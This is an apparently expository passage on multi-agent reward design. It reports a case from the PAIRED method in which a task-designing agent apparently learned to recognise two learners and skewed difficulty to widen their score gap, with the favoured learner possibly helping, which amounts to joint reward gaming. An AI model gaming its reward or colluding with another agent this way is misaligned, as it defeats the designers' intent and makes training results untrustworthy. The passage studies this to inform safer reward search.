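Several agents can also find shortcuts that one agent couldn't use alone. In a training method called PAIRED, one agent designs tasks for two learners and earns more reward when the gap between their scores is larger. The aim is to produce tasks that the weaker learner could still master. In a robotics version, the designer apparently learned to tell the learners apart, and made the task easy for one and much harder for the other. The favoured learner also gained from a larger gap, so it may have helped by returning to situations where the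 designer could recognise it. The researchers did not establish how the recognition worked.

A search that trains whole teams could expose joint shortcuts like this one if they lower the team's fitness. Testing each agent's reward separately, with fixed partners, could miss them. It is unknown whether searched team rewards are more or less vulnerable to such shortcuts than hand-designed ones.
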